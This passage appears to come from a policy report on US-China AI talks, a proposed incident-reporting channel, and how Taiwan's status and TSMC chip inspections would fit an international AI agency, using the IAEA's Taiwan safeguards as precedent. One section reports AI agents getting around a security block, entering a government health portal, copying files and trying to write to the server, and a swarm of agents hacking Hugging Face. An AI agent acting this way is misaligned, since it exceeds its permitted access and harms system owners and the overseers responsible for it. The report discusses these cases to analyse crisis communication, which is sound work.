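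The only new AI commitment announced after Shenzhen was military. Bessent said Trump and Xi had agreed that AI should not act autonomously in major military operations, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). That would go well beyond the Lima statement, because it would cover conventional weapons too. But the Chinese account contains only Xi's general remark about human control, and neither side has explained how the understanding would work, according to *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026). Until Beijing confirms Bessent's version, it is safer to treat it as an American description of a conversation.

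Accounts of the channel also differ. Kevin Rudd, the former Australian prime minister who heads the Asia Society, told the Chinese broadcaster by early October that he understood it was already running. Six weeks later, public statements still did not cover who would staff it or what would follow an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026). Both accounts could be true if the governments have exchanged contact details but settled little else.

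### What an incident channel does

An incident channel lets one government quickly tell another that something has gone wrong, or ask whether it has. Sun Chenghao of Tsinghua University told Lim and Kok that such a channel needs designated contact points, a system for classifying incidents, and emergency procedures. Officials would use it to establish facts and intentions early in a crisis, when a wrong guess can do the most damage.

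Unlike an IAEA-style agency, the channel requires no standing body, binding rules, inspectors or chip counts. Each government decides what to put in its messages, so neither has to reveal the military secrets that China has guarded most closely from inspectors. China would also join as an equal, with no threshold that might keep it behind the United States.

Sun argues that the two sides can begin without trusting each other, as long as they accept that they share vulnerabilities. George Chen of The Asia Group, an American advisory firm, expects the talks to have substance only after the two sides have built trust. Sun is right that they can set up a channel without trust, but Chen has a point about using it, since a government that receives a warning must decide whether to believe it.

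Earlier communication lines between the two countries have a poor record. American officials could not reach their Chinese counterparts in 1999, after American planes bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade. In February 2023, after the United States shot down a Chinese balloon, China's defence minister declined a call from the Pentagon. Manoj Harjani of the Singapore research school RSIS doubts that the two sides will use the new system effectively, and thinks it lacks a role for private companies. The lack of a role for companies may be the more serious problem, because a company will usually know about an AI accident before its government does.

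### If an American agent broke into a Chinese system

In June 2026 an OpenAI agent collecting medical data in Australia got around a security block. The Chinese broadcaster reported that it entered a government health data portal, obtained internal files and tried to write to the server. OpenAI apologised publicly on 28 September. If the portal had been Chinese, the incident would have involved a US company's agent and a Chinese government system.

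Technicians in Beijing would see an intruder working from American servers, copying files and trying to alter a government system, and it would look like espionage. Without a direct channel to Washington, China might accuse the United States publicly or hack something in return.

If each country had a contact point, China's could send a notice giving the time, the system affected and the source of the traffic, and ask whether Washington knew about the incident. The American contact point would then have to find out who was running the agent. If OpenAI traced the agent and stopped it within a day, Washington could reply with a list of the files the agent had taken. Chinese officials could check the list against their own logs, close the security hole and hold off on retaliation.

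Chinese officials would still have to take Washington's word that nobody had ordered the break-in. Comparing logs would expose a clumsy lie, but the agent's instructions would be in OpenAI's records, which the channel gives China no right to see. An inspector from an international agency would ask for those records first. Spies who were caught might even use the channel to blame a runaway agent.

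The example is easy to classify because the target was a government. In July, a swarm of 700 OpenAI agents hacked Hugging Face, an American platform where Chinese companies also publish models. It is less clear whether Washington would have to notify Beijing of that. If someone in a third country used a Chinese open model to attack an American hospital, Beijing might not know about that copy of the model and could do little to stop it.

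According to the Chinese broadcaster, CNN reported in September that a chatbot had led American analysts to misidentify a merchant ship's cargo as nuclear material, and that an officer caught the error just before the military acted. People in China remember the *Yinhe*, the cargo ship that the United States wrongly accused in 1993. Under the current plans, it is unclear whether an error like the chatbot's would go through the AI channel or the militaries' own crisis line.

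### What Chinese experts want on the agenda

Sun Bingyan, of the University of International Relations in Beijing, wants the two governments to agree on a framework before they discuss details. It would separate AI safety risks from the rules for research and development, and identify the incidents that need prompt exchange, according to 凤凰网's *围绕AI议题，中美后续沟通重点是什么？* (2026). This sorting could matter a good deal, because each country would find it easier to treat anything classed as a development rule, such as a cap on training, as a domestic matter.

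A commentary from the state-run China Economic Net proposed four topics for the talks: the boundaries for using AI, the controllability of systems, malicious use, and emergency response. It also recommended that the two countries assess risks together. It complained about technology and trade barriers, as Chinese commentaries usually do, but did not make their removal a condition for the talks or the joint risk assessment.

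Diao went further by saying that China and the United States had both the ability and the responsibility to manage the "pace and direction" of AI development. State radio carried his remarks less than two weeks after the Foreign Ministry had responded with hostility to American calls for a slowdown. Diao proposed no limit, and he may have meant only that governments should stay in charge. But a Chinese scholar can evidently discuss the speed of AI development in official media as something the two countries would manage together.

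The most specific suggestion in the Chinese press came from a foreign contributor, the legal scholar Gilad Abiri, who argued in his Caixin column that the two governments should next discuss what developers must do before they release a system. That fits with Bessent's plan to compare testing methods and would bring the talks closer to regulation than an alert system would. Like the others, Abiri starts from talks between governments rather than a new agency.

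### First step or substitute

On a hopeful reading, the channel will lead to limits that each side can verify. To report incidents, the two governments must agree on what counts as dangerous behaviour, and they would need the same definition to write a limit. Comparing tests could help them agree on what counts as good evidence. The Cold War offers some support for this hope, since Washington and Moscow signed a partial ban on nuclear tests in August 1963, two months after agreeing on their hotline. But they did not accept inspections of each other's missile bases until 1987, and AI is developing too fast for a 24-year wait to be very reassuring.

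The other reading is that direct talks let both powers look responsible while avoiding outside checks. Trump rejected global rules on the day he met Xi. Bessent said the next day that the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models was for American laboratories to keep their lead. Harjani expects the notification system to do little to slow the competition. China can discuss safety with Washington without telling the developing countries it champions at the UN anything about its own laboratories.

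So far the second reading fits the evidence better. Both governments confirm that the agreement includes talks and a channel, but the exchange of testing methods, which could lead to more, appears only in the American account. Still, "substitute" may overstate it, because no government has put forward a detailed inspection plan that the talks could replace. The talks would become a substitute if a government did so and Beijing or Washington replied that the dialogue was enough.

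If the United States and China shared incident reports with other countries, that would be an early sign that they wanted more than a private arrangement. They could do so through the UN or their national AI safety institutes, without admitting inspectors. Neither has proposed it. Australia, whose portal the agent entered, is not part of the channel.

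## How would Taiwan's status affect an international AI agency?

The China-US dialogue involves only those two countries, but an agency that tracked AI chips could not leave out Taiwan, because factories there make about 90% of the advanced logic chips that AI needs, according to the Stimson Center's *All-In on AI*. Taiwan, which officially calls itself the Republic of China, has its own elected government, and the People's Republic has never controlled it. Beijing claims the island and opposes its membership in any organisation where membership implies statehood. The United States has had no diplomatic relations with Taipei since 1979 and takes no position on sovereignty over the island, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Taiwan and the International Community* (2025).

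### Taiwan's place in the chip supply

TSMC, the leading Taiwanese chipmaker, manufactures chips designed by companies such as Nvidia, Apple and AMD. Its share of the world's contract chipmaking rose from 64.4% in 2024 to 69.9% in 2025, according to Focus Taiwan's *TSMC rides AI wave to net nearly 70% of global foundry market* (2026), which cited estimates by the research firm TrendForce. Focus Taiwan reported that the share reached a record 72.5% in the second quarter of 2026, when demand for AI servers was helping to keep TSMC's most advanced lines full. DW puts TSMC's share of the most advanced chips used in AI, which an agency would care about most, at over 90%.

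Some chip production is moving from Taiwan to the United States. The Trump administration wants American factories to meet 40% of US demand for advanced chips by the end of Trump's term, though Taiwan has said that shifting 40% of its chip capacity to the United States is impossible. AmCham Taiwan's *How Long Can Taiwan Ride the AI Wave?* (2026) cites J. Travis Mosier, a former US Commerce Department official, who expects a growing share of TSMC's output to come from Arizona while the "crown jewels" stay in Taiwan.

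Suppose Nvidia orders 10,000 processors from TSMC, and a data centre in Malaysia buys them. If Taiwan took part in the agency, inspectors could compare the number of chips that left the factory with the number that reached Malaysia. If it did not, they would have to rely on Nvidia's sales records and the buyer's, with no independent count of the chips leaving the factory. A register without Taiwan is possible, because Washington could make Nvidia hand over its records, but it would depend on American companies reporting honestly. Beijing is unlikely to find that reassuring, so it has its own reason to want inspectors at TSMC.

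### What Resolution 2758 settled

The Republic of China was a founding member of the UN. It kept China's seat after 1949, when Chiang Kai-shek's government lost the civil war and retreated to Taiwan. On 25 October 1971 the General Assembly adopted Resolution 2758, which recognised the People's Republic's delegates as China's "only legitimate representatives" at the UN. It also expelled "the representatives of Chiang Kai-shek" from the UN and its related organisations. The resolution does not mention Taiwan or the Republic of China by name.

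*China's Position Paper on the United Nations General Assembly Resolution 2758* (China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, 2025) argues that the resolution settled "once and for all" who represents the whole of China, including Taiwan. The ministry says that the UN admits only states and that Taiwan is part of China, so Taiwan has no right to send representatives. It also explains why the resolution does not use the name "Republic of China". In its view, Chiang's government lost the right to act for China in 1949, so the Assembly could not have used that name for it in 1971. The ministry also cites the use of "Taiwan, Province of China" in official UN documents and the UN lawyers' written view that the province has "no separate status".

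According to the Taipei Times (2025), Taiwan's foreign ministry replied that the resolution neither makes Taiwan part of China nor lets Beijing represent it, and that only Taiwan's elected government can speak for its 23 million people at the UN. A US State Department spokesperson similarly said in March 2025 that the resolution "does not preclude Taiwan's meaningful participation" in the UN system, the Congressional Research Service reports.

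The resolution's text alone better supports the narrower reading. The Assembly was deciding who would sit in China's seat, and some of the countries that voted for the resolution understood it that way. According to a United Nations record, Belgium said the day after the vote that if Taiwan's representatives had wanted to stay as a state other than China, the Assembly should have debated and settled that question. Beijing responds that most countries in the consultations accepted that Taiwan was part of China.

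UN practice tends to favor Beijing's position on Taiwan. The German Marshall Fund's *Exposing the PRC's Distortion of UN General Assembly Resolution 2758* rejects Beijing's legal interpretation of the resolution but acknowledges that UN bodies and officials have often gone along with it. Anyone designing an agency would have to plan for how UN officials act, regardless of the legal merits.

Taiwan's status gives China another reason to prefer the UN. If governments created an AI agency inside the UN system, Beijing would argue that Resolution 2758 already excluded Taiwan, and UN officials would probably agree. The founders of an agency outside the UN would have to write their own membership rule, and Taiwan's supporters could press for one broad enough to include it. No Chinese official appears to have cited Taiwan as a reason for calling the UN the main channel, so this benefit to Beijing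 is an inference and may not be a motive.

### Taiwan and the AI bodies that already exist

WAICO is outside the UN, but Taiwan has no obvious way to join. *World AI Cooperation Organisation established in Shanghai* describes WAICO as open to all sovereign states, though the unpublished agreement may state the rule differently. If the description is right, Taiwan could join only if WAICO's members treated it as a state, which China would not accept, or created another category of member.

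In late September 2025, Ma Zhaoxu called at the UN for all countries to have an equal part in decisions about AI. Chinese diplomats do not count Taiwan among "all countries". On 29 September, China's UN ambassador wrote to the Secretary-General to object that a few governments had raised Taiwan's "participation" in the UN (*Letter dated 29 September 2025 from the Permanent Representative of China*, China's Permanent Mission to the UN, 2025). A non-exhaustive search found no statement from 2025 or 2026 in which Beijing, Taipei or Washington discussed Taiwan's place in an international AI body.

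### How the IAEA kept inspecting Taiwan

The IAEA had to work out how to inspect Taiwan after Taiwan lost its place in the agency. It generally followed the UN on who represented China. In 1970 its General Conference accepted the Republic of China's credentials, citing the General Assembly's position, according to an IAEA resolution. On 9 December 1971, six weeks after the UN adopted Resolution 2758, the IAEA's Board adopted a similar one. The agency then began winding up its technical aid and research support in Taiwan, according to its *Report of the International Atomic Energy Agency* (1972).

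But three days before the Board's vote, Director General Sigvard Eklund had signed a safeguards agreement in Vienna with the Republic of China and the United States. The Board had approved it that February, and the agency published the text as INFCIRC/158 (IAEA, 1972).

The United States had been supplying Taiwan with nuclear equipment and material under a 1955 agreement, which gave Washington the right to check that none of it served a military purpose. INFCIRC/158 handed that job to the IAEA:

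1. Taipei and Washington jointly notify the agency of each transfer, and the agency adds the items to an inventory.
2. The inventory also covers any plutonium or other weapons-usable material that the listed reactors produce.
3. The agency applies safeguards to everything on the inventory, and Washington suspends its own inspection rights over those items.
4. If the agency can no longer safeguard an item, it removes the item from the inventory, and the American rights revive.

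That last provision probably helped the arrangement survive. If Beijing had forced the IAEA out of Taiwan, American inspectors could have taken its place.

Beijing never accepted the government that had signed, and in September 1972 it told the UN that Chiang's government had had no right to represent China since October 1949, according to a UN note. The inspections went ahead discreetly. A Romanian diplomat, Aninoiu (1972), reported that the agency was willing to inspect "in a tacit manner" while telling Beijing all the details. Canada, which was supplying Taiwan with a research reactor, also contacted the Chinese Foreign Ministry that year about the need to continue the inspections, according to a list of diplomatic cables at the Wilson Center.

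Beijing had something to gain from the IAEA's inspections in Taiwan. A U.S. State Department telegram from Vienna, *Nuclear Safeguards in ROC*, records that the IAEA's inspector general was worried by reports that Taiwan was trying to buy a pilot reprocessing plant from French suppliers. Such a plant separates plutonium from used fuel. Washington and the IAEA pressed Taiwan not to develop nuclear weapons, an aim Beijing shared, according to the National Security Archive.

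According to *IAEA*, by Taiwan's Nuclear Safety Commission, Taiwan's nuclear regulator agreed in 1998, through an exchange of letters with the IAEA, to the wider access and reporting required by the additional protocol, earlier than most of the agency's members did. Since 1995 the regulator has kept an expert in Vienna to deal with the agency, attached to Taiwan's economic and cultural office because Taiwan has no embassy there. For 2019 the IAEA concluded that all nuclear material in Taiwan was in peaceful use, a conclusion it reached for only 69 states, according to the IAEA's *The Safeguards Implementation Report for 2019* (2020).

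The IAEA's wording has moved towards Beijing's position even as its inspectors gained access. In 1972 the agency still listed the agreement under "China, Republic of". Its *Strengthening the Effectiveness and Improving the Efficiency of Agency Safeguards* (2025) counts 191 states with safeguards agreements in force and adds a footnote, "And Taiwan, China". In the next footnote, the agency says the names it uses imply no opinion on any territory's legal status. Beijing does not appear to have publicly endorsed the inspections or campaigned against them in recent years. The Taiwan footnote makes it easier for Beijing to stay silent, since it places Taiwan under China without making Taiwan a party.

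Taiwan submits to the IAEA's rules but has no vote on them. *Add Taiwan to the International Atomic Energy Agency*, a 2020 opinion article in Defense One, argued that Taiwan's record had earned it membership and blamed Beijing for blocking Taiwan's efforts to join international bodies.

### Membership under another name

Taiwan is a full member of some organisations, though never under the name "Taiwan" alone. It is the "Separate Customs Territory of Taiwan, Penghu, Kinmen and Matsu" in the World Trade Organization (WTO). It is "Chinese Taipei" in the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation forum (APEC), whose members are economies rather than states, and "Taipei, China" in the Asian Development Bank.

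Taiwan's access to UN bodies has depended on Beijing's consent. Taiwan attended the World Health Assembly as an observer from 2009 to 2016. The invitations stopped after Taiwan elected Tsai Ing-wen, a president who did not accept that the two sides belong to one China, and Beijing objected. The International Civil Aviation Organization invited Taiwan to its 2013 assembly as a guest and has not done so since. Outside the UN, the Central American Parliament expelled Taiwan, a permanent observer since 1999, in 2023 and invited Beijing to take its place.

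The table applies each model to an AI agency. The concessions are inferences from how the models have worked elsewhere.

| Model | Taiwan's role | Beijing concedes | Taipei concedes | Washington concedes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three-way agreement (IAEA) | Inspected, no vote | Direct dealings between the agency and Taipei | Access to chip plants without a say in the rules | Its own checks on whatever the agency covers |
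| Separate territory (WTO) | Full member | A vote for Taiwan | The name "Taiwan" | Bargaining power, to win a broader membership rule |
| Member economy (APEC) | Member of a forum | A seat for Taiwan | The name "Taiwan" | Binding rules and inspection |
| Observer (World Health Assembly) | Attends by invitation | An invitation it can later block | Any guarantee of access | Support for full membership |
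| Exclusion (civil aviation) | None | Nothing | Any say | A complete chip register |

The WTO model would suit Taipei best. The founders of an AI agency could admit any territory that controls its own chip exports, whether or not it is a state. Since 1994, American policy has been to support Taiwan's membership only in organisations that do not require statehood, so Washington could back this rule without changing its position. Beijing accepted such a rule in trade while negotiating its own entry to the WTO, and Taiwan joined three weeks after China. But all three memberships described here are in economic organisations, and Beijing would find it much harder to let Taiwan vote on whether a Chinese laboratory had trained a dangerous model.

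APEC's model would be easier for Beijing to accept because its commitments are not binding. It could work for comparing test methods, but not for counting chips. Inspectors cannot plan around observer status because the access it gives may end after the next Taiwanese election.

### Would a three-way agreement work for chips?

An arrangement like INFCIRC/158, under which the IAEA inspects Taiwan's nuclear reactors, seems the most likely compromise. It has worked for half a century, and Beijing, Taipei and Washington would not have to change their views of Taiwan's status. Inspectors would visit TSMC's factories instead of reactors. Taipei and the AI agency would agree on what inspectors could see, and Washington would be the third party to the agreement. Two differences from the nuclear case would make such an arrangement harder.

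In 1971 the United States supplied Taiwan's nuclear technology and could make inspections a condition of supply. Taiwan now makes the chips that other countries need for AI, so it could ask for more than it got then, such as a seat on a technical committee. The United States still has some influence, because American companies design many of the chips and are among TSMC's largest customers.

Beijing's interests also differ, because nuclear inspections restrained Taiwan, while a chip count would mostly restrain the places the chips go, including the mainland. It could reveal that chips were being smuggled to Chinese companies. Beijing would have more reason to accept the count if the agency also guaranteed China a supply of chips, because TSMC's records would then help show whether suppliers had delivered the promised chips.

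Taipei would worry about what Beijing might learn. In 1972 the IAEA was ready to tell Beijing everything about its inspections in Taiwan, and Taipei would not accept similar openness about TSMC's manufacturing methods. Inspectors could count finished chips, record their serial numbers and check where they were going without needing to see the production lines. Taipei could also insist on vetting the inspectors, as IAEA members do.

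A three-way agreement would also require Taipei to rely on Washington. The American push to move chip production has reduced Taiwanese people's trust in the United States, according to the Stimson Center, and the Lowy Institute's *Taiwan's two-speed AI economy* notes that Trump has called the island a "negotiating chip". Brookings' *The role of diplomacy in US management of cross-Strait relations* describes his administration's commitment to established US policy on Taiwan as uncertain. In February 2025 the State Department deleted a fact sheet's statement that the United States does not support Taiwan independence, which is unlikely to have reassured Beijing either. If Washington and Beijing negotiated access to TSMC between themselves, Taipei could fear that they were also bargaining over Taiwan's future.

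American arms sales to Taiwan have already stalled nuclear talks between Washington and Beijing, and an agreement covering Taiwan's factories would be more vulnerable to such disputes. However, INFCIRC/158, the IAEA safeguards agreement for Taiwan, has lasted through greater disruptions. It remained in use after the United States broke off diplomatic relations with Taipei in 1979 and after Beijing joined the IAEA in 1984.
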